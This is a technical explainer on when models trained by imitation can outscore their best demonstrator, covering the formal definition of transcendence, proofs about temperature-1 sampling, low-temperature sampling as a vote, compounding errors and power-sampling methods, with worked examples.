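# When a Model Trained by Imitation Can Beat Every Demonstrator It Learned From

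## What it means for an imitator to beat its best demonstrator

Imitation learning trains a computer program on recorded behaviour. From examples of what people, or other programs, did in various situations, the program learns to predict what they would do, without being told which actions were good. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, distinguish imitation learning, which uses only demonstrations, from offline reinforcement learning, which also uses a record of the reward that each action earned. Large language models start out as imitators in this sense, because developers first train them to predict text that people wrote. A chess program can learn the same way from transcripts of amateur games.

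An imitator is a program that learns only to predict the behaviour of its demonstrators, the people or programs that produced its training data. (Researchers usually call demonstrators "experts", even when they are weak chess players.) Some imitators outscore every one of their demonstrators, which is surprising because a perfect prediction of mediocre play should, it seems, be mediocre play. Whether a given imitator has done this depends on what "outscore" means.

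### The set-up

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) formalize the question in *Transcendence*. An input $x$ is a question, a chess position or any other situation that calls for a response. An output $y$ is one of finitely many possible answers. There are $k$ demonstrators, $f_1, \dots, f_k$, and $f_i(y \mid x)$ is the probability that demonstrator $i$ gives answer $y$ to input $x$. The demonstrators' answers are probabilistic because the same person may answer the same question differently on different days.

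The training data arise in three steps: draw an input from a distribution $p$, pick one of the demonstrators at random, and record that demonstrator's answer. Over many repetitions the recorded answers to $x$ follow the mixture, which is the plain average of the demonstrators' probabilities:

$$\bar f(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y \mid x)$$

Suppose three demonstrators face a question with two possible answers and give the right one with probabilities 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6. The mixture then assigns probability 0.7 to the right answer and 0.3 to the wrong one.

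The learner fits a model $f$ to these data by minimising the cross-entropy. For each recorded answer, the model pays a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability it had assigned to that answer, so the penalty is large when the model had thought the answer unlikely. The average penalty is

$$L(f) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\Big[-\sum_{y} \bar f(y \mid x)\,\log f(y \mid x)\Big]$$

and it reaches its minimum when $f$ equals the mixture $\bar f$. In the example, a model that puts 0.7 on the right answer has an average penalty of about 0.61 (in natural logarithms). A model that copies the best demonstrator and puts 0.9 on it has a penalty of about 0.76. Training therefore pulls the model away from the best demonstrator and towards the average of all three. It would do the same if the popular answer were the wrong one, because correctness appears nowhere in the formula.

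Correctness plays no part until someone evaluates the trained model. A reward $r(x, y)$ measures how good answer $y$ is for input $x$ by an outside standard, and the learner has no access to it. Zhang and colleagues assume only that, for every input, some answers earn more than others. A predictor's score on one input is its expected reward when it samples an answer from its own probabilities. Its overall score, $R_{p_{\text{test}}}(f)$, is the average of this score over inputs drawn from a test distribution $p_{\text{test}}$, which may differ from $p$.

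Temperature is a setting that controls how a trained model samples its answers. At 1, the model uses the probabilities it learned in training. Below 1, probability shifts towards the most likely answers, and at 0 the model gives only the most likely one.

### The definition of transcendence

Write $\hat f$ for the trained model. Zhang and colleagues define transcendence as the case in which

$$R_{p_{\text{test}}}(\hat f) > \max_{i} R_{p_{\text{test}}}(f_i)$$

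The inequality means that the model's average reward on the test inputs is higher than the best demonstrator's. It is also applied to the model at lower temperatures, which is the more interesting case.

The maximum is taken after averaging each demonstrator's reward over all the test inputs, so the model has to beat the one demonstrator with the highest average and may lose to other demonstrators on particular questions. Each demonstrator's average also includes lapses. If the right move earns 1 and any other earns 0, a player who finds the right move nine times in ten in some position scores 0.9 there, and a model can beat that score by always playing the player's usual move. Transcendence also depends on the reward and the test distribution, so the same model may transcend its demonstrators on openings and fall short of them on endgames.

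The definition comes with several idealisations. The learner has unlimited data, so it knows the mixture exactly. It can choose any function, regardless of the model's architecture or training procedure. All demonstrators face the same distribution of inputs, every possible input has some chance of appearing in training, and each demonstrator is equally likely to supply the answer. Zhang and colleagues also leave out the later training that turns a language model into a chatbot, because they assume the model has already learned the relevant knowledge from cross-entropy training.

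An unrestricted learner with unlimited data reproduces the demonstrators' mistakes as faithfully as their good answers. Under all these assumptions together, the trained model is the mixture, and Zhang and colleagues prove that sampling from it at temperature 1 can never produce transcendence. They add that the result may not hold if some demonstrators are more likely than others to answer a given input.

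A more basic departure from the idealisation is that real demonstrators don't cover every position. Chess has so many possible games that, after roughly the fifteenth move, even all the demonstrators together cannot have covered the positions that arise. A model then has to generalise from similar positions, and the definition does not account for how well it does so.

### Four standards of "superhuman"

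In *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, Cunningham (2023) distinguishes four things people may mean when they say that an AI beats humans, one of which is that it beats the best demonstrator. He considers questions with numerical answers and measures error by the squared distance from the correct answer. Let $a$ be the correct answer to a question and $a_i$ the answer of person $i$. Each standard requires the AI's mean squared error to be no larger than a particular human benchmark.

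An invented example shows how much the benchmarks can differ. Two people estimate the heights of two towers. Anna misses the first by 1 metre and the second by 5, so her squared errors are 1 and 25, with a mean of 13. Boris misses the first by 3 metres and the second by 1, so his squared errors are 9 and 1, with a mean of 5. In the third column of the table, one of them guesses too high and the other too low on each tower. In the last column, both always guess too high. Each miss is the same size in both columns.

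| Standard | Human benchmark | Opposite directions | Same direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Average of the people's errors: $\frac{1}{k}\sum_i \mathbb{E}[(a-a_i)^2]$ | 9 | 9 |
| Medium | Error of their averaged answer: $\mathbb{E}[(a-\frac{1}{k}\sum_i a_i)^2]$ | 2.5 | 6.5 |
| Strong | Error of the best person overall: $\min_i \mathbb{E}[(a-a_i)^2]$ | 5 | 5 |
| Super-strong | Error of the best person on each question: $\mathbb{E}[\min_i (a-a_i)^2]$ | 1 | 1 |

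Three of the standards always rank in the same order, because the best person overall cannot have a larger error than the average person, and picking the best person afresh for every question cannot do worse than picking one person for all of them. The medium standard has no fixed place in this order. It is always at least as demanding as the weak one, because the error of an average is never larger than the average of the errors, but it can be more or less demanding than the strong one, as Cunningham points out. When Anna and Boris err in opposite directions, their errors partly cancel and the averaged answer (2.5) beats Boris (5). When they err in the same direction, little cancels and Boris does better than the average (6.5). Unequal skill can also make the average worse than the best person. If one person is always exact and another is always 10 metres out, averaging their answers gives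 a larger error than using the first person's alone.

Transcendence is Cunningham's strong standard with reward instead of squared error and a strict inequality instead of "no larger than". It is therefore much weaker than it may sound. A model that answers questions about water as a hydrologist would and questions about insects as an entomologist would beats both specialists on a test that covers both subjects, even though every answer it gives is one that a specialist could have given. Zhang and colleagues similarly caution that their own results are no evidence that a model can find solutions that a human expert could not.

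Cunningham thinks that imitation can easily meet the first three standards, by reducing noise and combining different people's expertise, but that the fourth needs something more, such as the ability to infer an answer that nobody in the data knew. This seems too strict for numerical answers, because averaging alone can beat the best person on a question. If one person guesses 3 metres too high and another 3 metres too low, their average is exactly right. Answers to questions like "which move?" have to come from a list and can't be averaged this way, and the limits on combining demonstrators are different there.

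All four standards assume a truth that does not depend on the demonstrators, which is surprisingly hard to find. Cunningham observes that many benchmarks treat human labels as the correct answers. If people label a photograph of a wolf "dog", a model that correctly answers "wolf" loses a point. In some tasks human judgement even defines success. A sentence means, more or less, what ordinary readers take it to mean, so no machine could understand it better than all of them. Chess does not have this problem, since the rules determine who has won.

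### How the question arose

Researchers in robotics and reinforcement learning had studied flawed demonstrators for some time. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019) contains an early theorem for inverse reinforcement learning, in which the learner first estimates the reward the demonstrator was pursuing and then searches for behaviour that earns as much of it as possible. The theorem guarantees that the learner improves on the demonstrator if, roughly, the demonstrator leaves enough room for improvement, the reward estimate is accurate enough, and the search comes close to the best behaviour. The gain comes from optimising a reward, which a pure imitator does not do.

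Beliaev and colleagues' algorithm doesn't use rewards, but it requires a record of who produced each demonstration, such as which player played each game. It uses this to estimate how skilled each demonstrator is in each kind of situation, and relies less on demonstrations from those who seem less skilled in that situation. They report that the trained program can outperform the best demonstrator. The learner in Zhang and colleagues' set-up has only a pool of answers from unnamed sources.

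Cunningham put the question to ordinary imitation in October 2023, with language models chiefly in mind, and remarked that he had found surprisingly little discussion of it. He proposed five mechanisms by which an imitator could beat humans:

- It can average out the noise in human answers.
- It can draw on different specialists for different topics.
- It can interpolate between what different people know.
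- It can start from better prior assumptions about the world than people do.
- It can put to use tacit knowledge, which people apply in their judgements but cannot spell out.

He called the evidence unclear, partly because of the problem with human labels.

Zhang and colleagues then gave the formal definition in June 2024, in the paper *Transcendence*, which they presented that December at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. Zhang and Malach (2024) say in a plain-language companion of the same name that a chess program called Maia gave them the idea. Its developers had trained one version only on games by players rated between 1100 and 1200, yet it consistently played at around 1500.

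Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, keep the definition and relax the idealisations around it. Each demonstrator may now have his own distribution of inputs, so that a lawyer answers more questions about law than a cryptographer does, and the test may contain inputs that never occurred in training. This leads them to three modes of transcendence:

- Skill denoising: all demonstrators answer the same kinds of question and make independent errors, which a vote among them can cancel.
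- Skill selection: demonstrators have different specialities and answer mostly within them, so the model can follow the specialist on each topic.
- Skill generalisation: no demonstrator knows the answer, but the model can work it out by combining what several of them know.

The three modes correspond roughly to the first three of Cunningham's mechanisms. None of the modes corresponds to tacit knowledge, and better priors appear only indirectly. Abreu and colleagues explain generalisation by a learner's preference for simple solutions, which is a kind of prior. They also exclude what they call skill discovery from their scheme.

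## Why sampling from a perfect imitation cannot beat the best demonstrator

A perfect imitator that samples its answers at temperature 1 gets the average of its demonstrators' scores, which cannot exceed the best demonstrator's score. This is why the impossibility result of Zhang and colleagues (their Proposition 1) holds.

### The proof

Write $r_x(f) = \sum_y f(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)$ for the score of a predictor $f$ on input $x$. Since the trained model $\hat f$ equals the mixture $\bar f$,

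$$R_{p_{\text{test}}}(\hat f) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{test}}}\big[r_x(\bar f)\big].$$

Expected reward is linear in the probabilities, so averaging the demonstrators' probabilities also averages their rewards:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{test}}}\big[r_x(\bar f)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{test}}}\Big[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} r_x(f_i)\Big] = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R_{p_{\text{test}}}(f_i).$$

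And the average is at most the maximum:

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R_{p_{\text{test}}}(f_i) \le \max_i R_{p_{\text{test}}}(f_i).$$

The two sides are equal only when all the demonstrators score the same. In the earlier example with three demonstrators, the imitator scores 0.7 and the best demonstrator scores 0.9.

A perfect imitator averages the demonstrators' probabilities, not their answers, and the difference matters for numerical questions. If Anna and Boris estimate the heights of towers, an imitator of both gives Anna's guess half the time and Boris's the other half. Its expected error is therefore the average of their errors, which is larger than the error of their averaged guess.

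Abreu and colleagues trained a small language model on text from simulated demonstrators, each of whom knew the same share of the facts about a set of fictional entities. At temperature 1 the model's accuracy stayed close to that share, as the proposition predicts.

### What the proof assumes

Four assumptions carry the argument, and dropping any of them can let the model beat its demonstrators.

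- *The model samples at temperature 1.* At lower temperatures it no longer reproduces the mixture, and it can win if the demonstrators' most common answers are good enough.
- *Every demonstrator is equally likely to supply the answer to any given input.* Unequal but fixed shares change nothing, because a weighted average is still no larger than the maximum. Shares that vary from input to input can help, if the people who answer a question most often are also good at it.
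- *The learner can represent any function.* A more limited learner ends up with whichever of its available functions has the lowest cross-entropy against the mixture. That function may lack some of the demonstrators' errors, or some of their good answers.
- *The training data cover the test inputs.* The cross-entropy does not depend on answers to inputs that never occur in training, so on those inputs the model need not match the mixture. It may do better than every demonstrator or much worse. Zhang and colleagues note that any extension of their theory to reasoning, or to combining pieces of knowledge, has to give up this assumption.

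If every test input has some chance of appearing in training, the proof holds for any test distribution.

### Tasks with more than one step

The proposition concerns a single answer, but a chess game or an essay consists of many choices in a row. An invented two-step task, which succeeds only if both steps are right, shows why this difference matters. Demonstrator A always gets the first step right but gets the second right only 20% of the time. Demonstrator B's rates are the reverse. Each of them therefore completes the task 20% of the time.

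Suppose that the second step looks the same whatever happened at the first, and that the imitator sees only the current step. It then mixes A and B independently at each step and is right with probability $(1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.6$ each time. At temperature 1, it completes the task $0.6 \times 0.6 = 36\%$ of the time, which beats both demonstrators. The proposition still holds when steps are scored one at a time, since A, B and the imitator all get 60% of steps right. The imitator can do better on the whole task because both steps must be right, so the success rates are multiplied, and the product of two averages can be larger than the average of two products.

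Now let the imitator see the history, meaning what it did at the first step. A right first step is five times as likely to come from A as from B, so A supplied 5/6 of the second steps that follow a right first step in the training data. The imitator reproduces these shares and gets the second step right with probability

$$\tfrac{5}{6} \times 0.2 + \tfrac{1}{6} \times 1 = \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

The imitator that uses the history completes the task $0.6 \times \tfrac{1}{3} = 20\%$ of the time, as often as its demonstrators. After a good first step, it in effect predicts what A would do next, so it reproduces A's weakness. Training favours this imitator over one that ignores the history, because the history makes the next step easier to predict and so lowers the cross-entropy.

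Ignoring the history does not always help. Suppose A always passes an obstacle on the left and B always passes it on the right, so both succeed every time. An imitator that picks a side at random, independently at each of two steps, will pick different sides half the time and hit the obstacle.

The proposition does apply to sequences if the "answer" is the whole sequence, meaning a complete response in text, or a complete plan in chess for what to play against anything the opponent might do. An imitator that uses the full history behaves as if it had picked one demonstrator at random and followed that one throughout, so it gets the demonstrators' average score. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) likewise treats a language model's entire response as one action. Applying the proposition to each move or word and then multiplying the results is a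 mistake, as the 36% shows.

Language models are closer to the imitator that uses the history, because they read all the text so far. The same is true of Zhang and colleagues' chess program, which reads the game as a list of moves. They report that its internal representations of games reflect who the players are, although this alone does not establish that its moves depend on that information. A program given only the current board would fall between the imitator that uses the history and one that ignores it, because a position often contains some evidence of what kind of player reached it.

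### Why real imitators often fall below the average

A real imitator learns from a finite number of examples, so it only approximates the mixture. Small errors in the approximation can do a lot of harm over a long sequence. During training, the model predicts each step from a correct record of the earlier steps, but in use it must continue from its own output, as *Quantifying the Stability of Multi-Step Reasoning via Error Amplification* (2026) describes for models that reason in steps. One mistake can put it in a situation that no demonstrator ever reached.

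Suppose an imitator has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each of 100 steps, and each correct step earns one point. If mistakes don't affect later steps, the imitator loses one point on average. If it never recovers from its first mistake, it loses about 37 on average. When mistakes are rare and the imitator can't recover from them, the expected loss grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

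*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a bound of this kind for behaviour cloning, which imitates a demonstrator by directly predicting their actions. If the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation, the expected shortfall is at most of order $|S|H^2/N$, where $|S|$ is the number of possible situations, $H$ the number of steps and $N$ the number of recorded demonstrations. In the worst case, no other method does better, even if the learner can ask the demonstrator for advice along the way.

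The picture is more favourable for learners that use the same parameters at every step, as language models do. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analyse imitators trained with cross-entropy. For a demonstrator whose actions are deterministic, they prove that with probability at least $1 - \delta$ the shortfall is at most

$$8R \cdot \frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

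where $R$ is the largest total reward a sequence can earn, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies (ways of behaving) that the learner can represent, and $n$ is the number of recorded sequences. The number of steps does not appear. If every step can earn a point, $R$ grows with the length of the task, but the bound then grows only in proportion to the length and not with its square. This is compatible with the older bound, which allows a separate rule for every step and so makes $\log|\Pi|$ itself grow with $H$.

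Foster and colleagues' result assumes that the learner can represent the demonstrator's behaviour exactly. Their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game were consistent with this result. When they scaled rewards to the length of the task, longer tasks did not produce larger shortfalls. Their experiments with generated text were mostly consistent with it too, but less clearly.

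A pool of demonstrators is harder to imitate than a single consistent one because their disagreements make the mixture random, even if each of them always gives the same answer. For random demonstrators, Foster and colleagues prove that the shortfall in general shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving it takes four times as much data instead of twice as much. When every step can earn a point, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the length. The slower rate comes from disagreement that affects the outcome, so two players who prefer different but equally good moves don't contribute to it.

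Compounding errors are a bigger concern in robotics than in chess or text. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) describes them as milder when the actions come from a finite list. For continuous actions, such as the forces a motor applies, it cites a proof that no change to the learning procedure can rule out errors that grow exponentially. Foster and colleagues' walking robot used continuous actions and showed no such growth, so the proof seems to describe what can happen more than what usually does. The amount of data also matters. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) examined how many planned actions a robot should carry out before it checks its sensors again, and found that compounding errors significantly affected the answer only with the smallest data set, of 100 demonstrations.

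### Failing to learn from a demonstrator who is always right

An imitator can fail even if its demonstrator never errs. Joshi and colleagues consider questions that have several correct answers and a demonstrator who always answers correctly. The learner has a finite list of candidate marking schemes, each specifying the correct answers to every question. One scheme is the true one, but the learner does not know which.

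The usual way to learn from such data is maximum likelihood (equivalently, minimising cross-entropy on a finite data set), which selects the policy that makes the recorded answers most probable. Suppose the possible answers are 0 and 1, and that one scheme accepts only 0 while the other accepts both. If only 0 is correct, every demonstration is a 0, which is consistent with both schemes. A policy that answers 0 to every question from the training data and 1 to every new question fits the data perfectly, so maximum likelihood may select it, even though it is almost always wrong when almost all the test questions are new. A neural network would probably answer 0 throughout, but this would be because of how networks generalise, since both policies have the same likelihood.

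Joshi and colleagues then limit the learner to one policy per scheme, which picks uniformly at random among the answers the scheme accepts. Maximum likelihood can fail here too. Suppose the true scheme accepts 11 answers to a question, a false scheme accepts 10, and the demonstrator always gives the only answer that both accept. The false scheme's policy gives that answer with probability 1/10, and the true scheme's policy gives it with probability 1/11. Maximum likelihood therefore selects the false scheme, and the learner is right 10% of the time, however many demonstrations it sees. With more possible answers, its accuracy can be arbitrarily close to zero.

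Maximum likelihood works if the demonstrator's behaviour belongs to a small, known set of policies. Joshi and colleagues regard this as a strong assumption, because it requires modelling how particular people write their solutions, not just what makes a solution correct. They study two methods that need only the list of schemes.

The simpler method discards every scheme that rejects any demonstration, then gives the answer that most of the remaining schemes accept. If all the remaining schemes accept some answer, the method gives such an answer and must be right. If no answer satisfies them all, the next demonstration eliminates at least one scheme. With $N$ schemes the method makes at most $N - 1$ mistakes, but in the worst case the number of demonstrations it needs is proportional to $N$. That is impractical for schemes as complex as a neural network, because $N$ grows exponentially with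 the number of parameters.

The improved method gives every scheme a starting weight of 1 and chooses the answer whose accepting schemes have the largest total weight. After receiving the demonstrator's answer, it sets the weight of every scheme that rejects this answer to zero and doubles the weight of every scheme that accepts it but rejects the method's own answer. Because the method chose the answer with the largest total weight, the doubling never adds more weight than the deletions remove, so the total never rises above $N$. But each mistake doubles the weight of the true scheme, which reaches $2^M$ after $M$ mistakes. Therefore $2^M \le N$, and $M \le \log_2 N$. For 1,024 schemes, this means at most 10 mistakes, compared with a limit of 1,023 for the majority vote.

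The improved method needs on the order of $(\log N + \log\frac{1}{\delta})/\varepsilon$ demonstrations to come within $\varepsilon$ of the demonstrator's score with probability at least $1 - \delta$, if the demonstrator is always right. It may need on the order of $(\log N + \log\frac{1}{\delta})/\varepsilon^2$ if the demonstrator is sometimes wrong. With a pool of demonstrators, the method is guaranteed only a score close to their average.

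Chakraborty and Ma (2026), in *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations*, prove that a learner that gives one answer cannot in general avoid the $1/\varepsilon^2$. They then allow it to give $k$ answers to each question and count only the best. For any $k \ge 2$, and however poor the demonstrator, the number of demonstrations needed falls to the order of

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\frac{\log N}{\log k} + \log\frac{1}{\delta}\right).$$

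If the learner has to match the demonstrator under all $N$ schemes at once, the improvement from $1/\varepsilon^2$ to $1/\varepsilon$ remains, but the further gain from increasing $k$ can disappear.

Their explanation uses a question with two possible answers. The demonstrator gives the right one with probability $\frac{1}{2} + 2\varepsilon$, or 52% of the time when $\varepsilon = 0.01$. A learner allowed only one answer has to find out which answer the demonstrator gives slightly more often, which takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ demonstrations, or 10,000 in this case. If the learner is allowed two answers, it can give both and needs no demonstrations.

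That learner outscores the demonstrator without learning anything, because it gets two attempts to his one. Someone still has to pick the right answer out of the two, and Chakraborty and Ma leave the effect of an imperfect judge to future work. Once it has enough data, the learner with one answer can beat the demonstrator on equal terms by always giving the answer he favours. It is then right every time, while a perfect imitator sampling at temperature 1 is still right only 52% of the time.

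## How low-temperature sampling turns imitation into a vote

A model sampled at temperature 0 always gives the answer it rates most probable. If it has learned from a pool of demonstrators, that is the answer with the highest average probability across the pool, so sampling this way works much like taking a vote. The vote can be right even if every demonstrator is wrong more often than not. But if the most popular answer is wrong, the model makes that mistake every time, while each demonstrator may make it only sometimes.

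### The temperature formula

Let $q(y)$ be the probability that a trained model assigns to answer $y$ on some input. Sampling at temperature $\tau$ raises each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

$$q_\tau(y) = \frac{q(y)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{y'} q(y')^{1/\tau}}$$

At temperature 1 nothing changes. At 0.5 the formula squares the probabilities, so an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes four times as likely. At 0.1 it becomes 1,024 times as likely. As $\tau$ approaches 0, all the probability moves to the mode, the single most probable answer. (If several answers tie for first place, they share it equally.)

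In an invented example, a question has three possible answers, L, C and R, and only C is correct. Demonstrator 1 gives them with probabilities 0.55, 0.45 and 0, and demonstrator 2 with probabilities 0, 0.45 and 0.55, so each is right 45% of the time. The imitator learns the average, 0.275, 0.45 and 0.275, and at temperature 1 it is also right 45% of the time. Temperature 0.5 squares these probabilities, to about 0.076, 0.203 and 0.076, and rescales them to sum to 1, which raises C's share to 57%. The imitator beats both demonstrators at every temperature below 1.

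Zhang and colleagues define temperature slightly differently. The softmax function exponentiates a list of numbers and rescales the results to add up to 1. Language models normally divide their logits, the network's raw scores, by $\tau$ and then apply softmax. Logits equal the logarithms of the probabilities up to a constant, so the exponential cancels the logarithm, which gives the power formula above. Zhang and colleagues instead divide the probabilities themselves by $\tau$ before applying softmax, so answer $y$ gets a weight of $\exp(q(y)/\tau)$. This does not return the original distribution at temperature 1, as the table shows for the share of correct answers in the example.

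| Temperature | Power formula | Softmax of the probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 37% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 42% |
| 0.2 | 85% | 55% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |

The two versions agree at 0, and the proofs below use only what happens as the temperature approaches 0, so they work for both.

### When a low temperature is enough

Write $\hat f_\tau$ for the trained model at temperature $\tau$ and $\hat f_{\max}$ for the model at temperature 0. Zhang and colleagues' Proposition 2 is that

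$$R_{p_{\text{test}}}(\hat f_{\max}) > \max_i R_{p_{\text{test}}}(f_i)$$

holds if and only if there is some threshold between 0 and 1 such that the model beats the best demonstrator at every temperature from 0 up to the threshold.

If the model beats the best demonstrator at every temperature in a range that includes 0, then the mode does too, because the model's score at temperature 0 is the mode's score. Conversely, suppose the mode beats the best demonstrator by some margin. The model's score is an average of rewards weighted by its probabilities. As the temperature falls toward 0, these probabilities approach those of the mode, so the model's score approaches the mode's score. The model must therefore also beat that demonstrator at all temperatures close enough to 0.

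The proposition does not give the threshold or settle whether a moderate temperature can succeed where 0 fails, but an example shows that it can. Suppose a single demonstrator answers two kinds of question equally often, each with two possible answers. He is right 90% of the time on the first kind and 49% on the second, or 69.5% overall. At temperature 0 the model is always right on the first kind and always wrong on the second, so it scores only 50%. At temperature 0.5 it is right about 99% and 48% of the time, or 73% overall. A moderate reduction in temperature removes most of the errors on questions where the demonstrator is usually right, and adds few where he is wrong slightly more often than right.

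Proposition 3 covers the simplest case in which the mode is certain to be a best answer. A single demonstrator gives a best answer with probability $1-\rho$ and picks uniformly at random from all possible answers with probability $\rho$. With 20 legal moves, one of them best, and $\rho = 0.9$, the demonstrator plays the best move with probability $0.1 + 0.9/20 = 0.145$ and each of the others with probability 0.045. The imitator plays the best move 14.5% of the time at temperature 1. At temperature 0 it always plays the best move, as it would for any $\rho$ below 1.

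This result depends heavily on the mistakes being spread evenly across moves. If the demonstrator plays the best move 40% of the time and the same tempting blunder 60% of the time, the model at temperature 0 always blunders. Real mistakes probably lie between these extremes, since more players will take a pawn that looks free than make a pointless retreat.

### Averaging probabilities and counting favourites

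Zhang and colleagues describe low-temperature sampling as a majority vote among the demonstrators. This is accurate if each demonstrator always gives the same answer to the same question. Otherwise the model averages the demonstrators' probabilities, and the answer with the highest average may not be the one that the most demonstrators favour.

In the example with L, C and R, demonstrator 1 favours L and demonstrator 2 favours R, so counting favourites gives L and R one vote each and C none. Averaging selects C because the demonstrators partly agree on it, while their errors go to different answers. Zhang and colleagues illustrate their idea with a similar pair of demonstrators, each of whom usually gives a bad answer.

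Averaging demonstrators' probabilities can also do worse than counting each demonstrator's favourite answer. Suppose two demonstrators give the right answer 51% of the time and the same wrong answer otherwise, while a third always gives that wrong answer. The right answer is the favourite of two of the three, but its average probability is only $(0.51 + 0.51 + 0)/3 = 0.34$, so the wrong answer wins the average. A demonstrator who always gives the same answer has more influence than one whose answers vary, whether or not he is right. A demonstrator who supplied twice as much of the data would also have twice the weight.

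An imitator trained on answers from unnamed sources cannot count each demonstrator's favourite answer, because nothing in the data links answers from the same person. How often the averaged vote is right depends on how accurate the demonstrators are and whether they tend to make the same mistakes.

### When the most probable answer is a bad one

Lowering the temperature makes a model worse if the most common answer is wrong. If the demonstrators together give the right answer 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 60% of the time, the model scores 40% at temperature 1, 31% at 0.5 and 0% at 0. A finite data set adds a further risk, because at temperature 0 a tiny error in the learned probabilities can reverse the choice between two almost equally popular answers.

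Drawing more answers doesn't help. In *Best-of-Majority*, Di, Ji and colleagues (2025) study a procedure that samples many answers to one question and returns the most frequent. They construct cases in which several wrong answers are each more probable than the right one, and prove that in these cases the procedure's expected shortfall stays above a fixed amount however many answers it samples. This can happen even if the procedure weights each vote by the answer's true reward, because a mediocre answer with enough votes outweighs a rare excellent one.

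Their alternative discards answers that come up too rarely, then chooses among the rest with a reward model, a separate model that estimates how good an answer is. They tested it on MATH500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, with 500 samples per problem from a small language model. When the method could submit only one answer, it solved between 86.0% and 87.4% of the problems, depending on the cutoff for rarity. The plain vote solved 86.4%, and choosing by the reward model alone solved 83.6%. The advantage over voting was therefore at most one percentage point, and it came from the reward model, which a pure imitator doesn't have.

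Graded rewards create a different problem, because the most probable answer may not have the highest expected reward. Suppose a driver asks passers-by which motorway exit leads to the hospital, and 40% say exit 10, 30% say exit 4 and 30% say exit 3. Suppose also that these shares are the chances that each exit is right, and that the driver earns 1 for the right exit, minus 0.1 for each exit she is off by. Exit 10, the most common answer, has an expected reward of 0.61, while exit 4 has 0.73 because it is right or nearly right 60% of the time. At temperature 0, an imitator of the passers-by still picks exit 10, because it ignores how close the answers are to one another.

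### Letters, whole texts and final answers

The propositions treat an answer as a single choice, but a language model writes its answer in tokens (words or pieces of words) and applies the temperature to each one separately. The most probable first token may not be the start of the most probable answer.

Zhang and colleagues' chess model writes its moves one character at a time, which makes this easy to see. Suppose that in some position the model assigns a probability of 0.45 to one queen move and 0.11 to each of five knight moves. The queen move is about four times as likely as any other. But queen moves begin with Q and knight moves with N, and N has a total probability of 0.55. At temperature 0 the model therefore writes N and ends up with a knight move. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 letter by letter reduces the queen move's probability from 45% to 40%, while applying the same temperature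 to whole moves would raise it to 77%. If the queen move is the right one, the familiar way of lowering the temperature makes this model worse. (If all five knight moves are good and the queen move is a blunder, it makes the model better.)

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, prove that the two procedures differ in general. Let $p(s)$ be the probability of a complete text $s$, and let $\alpha = 1/\tau$. The weight of a possible next token $t$, given the text so far, is

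$$\Big(\sum_{s \text{ continuing with } t} p(s)\Big)^{\alpha} \quad\text{or}\quad \sum_{s \text{ continuing with } t} p(s)^{\alpha}.$$

The left expression describes ordinary low-temperature sampling, which sums the probabilities of all continuations and then raises the total to a power. The right expression describes the *power distribution*, which raises the probability of each complete text to the power before summing. With $\alpha = 2$, the letter N has a weight of $0.55^2 = 0.3025$ on the left and $5 \times 0.11^2 = 0.0605$ on the right, while Q has a weight of 0.2025 on both.

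Sampling from the power distribution is hard because its normalising constant is a sum over every possible text. In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) use the term *sharpening* for shifting a model towards its own most confident answers. They point out that computing the probability of a given text is easy, but finding the most probable text is NP-hard in the worst case, so no efficient method is likely to exist. Sharpening cannot add information to the model, so any improvement has to come from answers the model could already produce but rarely did. They sampled 50 responses to each question and kept the most probable one. Across seven models and six tasks, this often beat choosing the most likely token at each step. For one of the models, they also found that correct solutions to mathematics problems tended to be more probable than incorrect ones.

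Karan and Du approximate the power distribution by repeated rewriting. Their algorithm regenerates a draft from a random point onward, then randomly keeps or rejects the new continuation, favoring more probable texts. It generates nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model for mathematics, ordinary sampling solved 49.6% of MATH500, token-by-token sampling at low temperature solved 69.0%, and their algorithm solved 74.8%. Lowering the temperature in the usual way achieved most of the improvement, despite the theoretical flaw. An intermediate value of $\alpha = 4$, which corresponds to a temperature of 0.25, worked best. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) describes a variant that is more than ten times faster.

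The power distribution itself probably does not explain these gains, though. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) find in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* that, at realistic budgets, such algorithms do not come close to sampling from it. In practice they keep the most probable candidates and discard the rest, almost regardless of $\alpha$. With the general-purpose base model Qwen2.5-7B, one of these algorithms solved 70.6% of MATH500. A cruder method solved 70.0% by developing 16 drafts in parallel and replacing them every 64 tokens with copies of the four most probable. Ordinary low-temperature sampling solved 63.1%.

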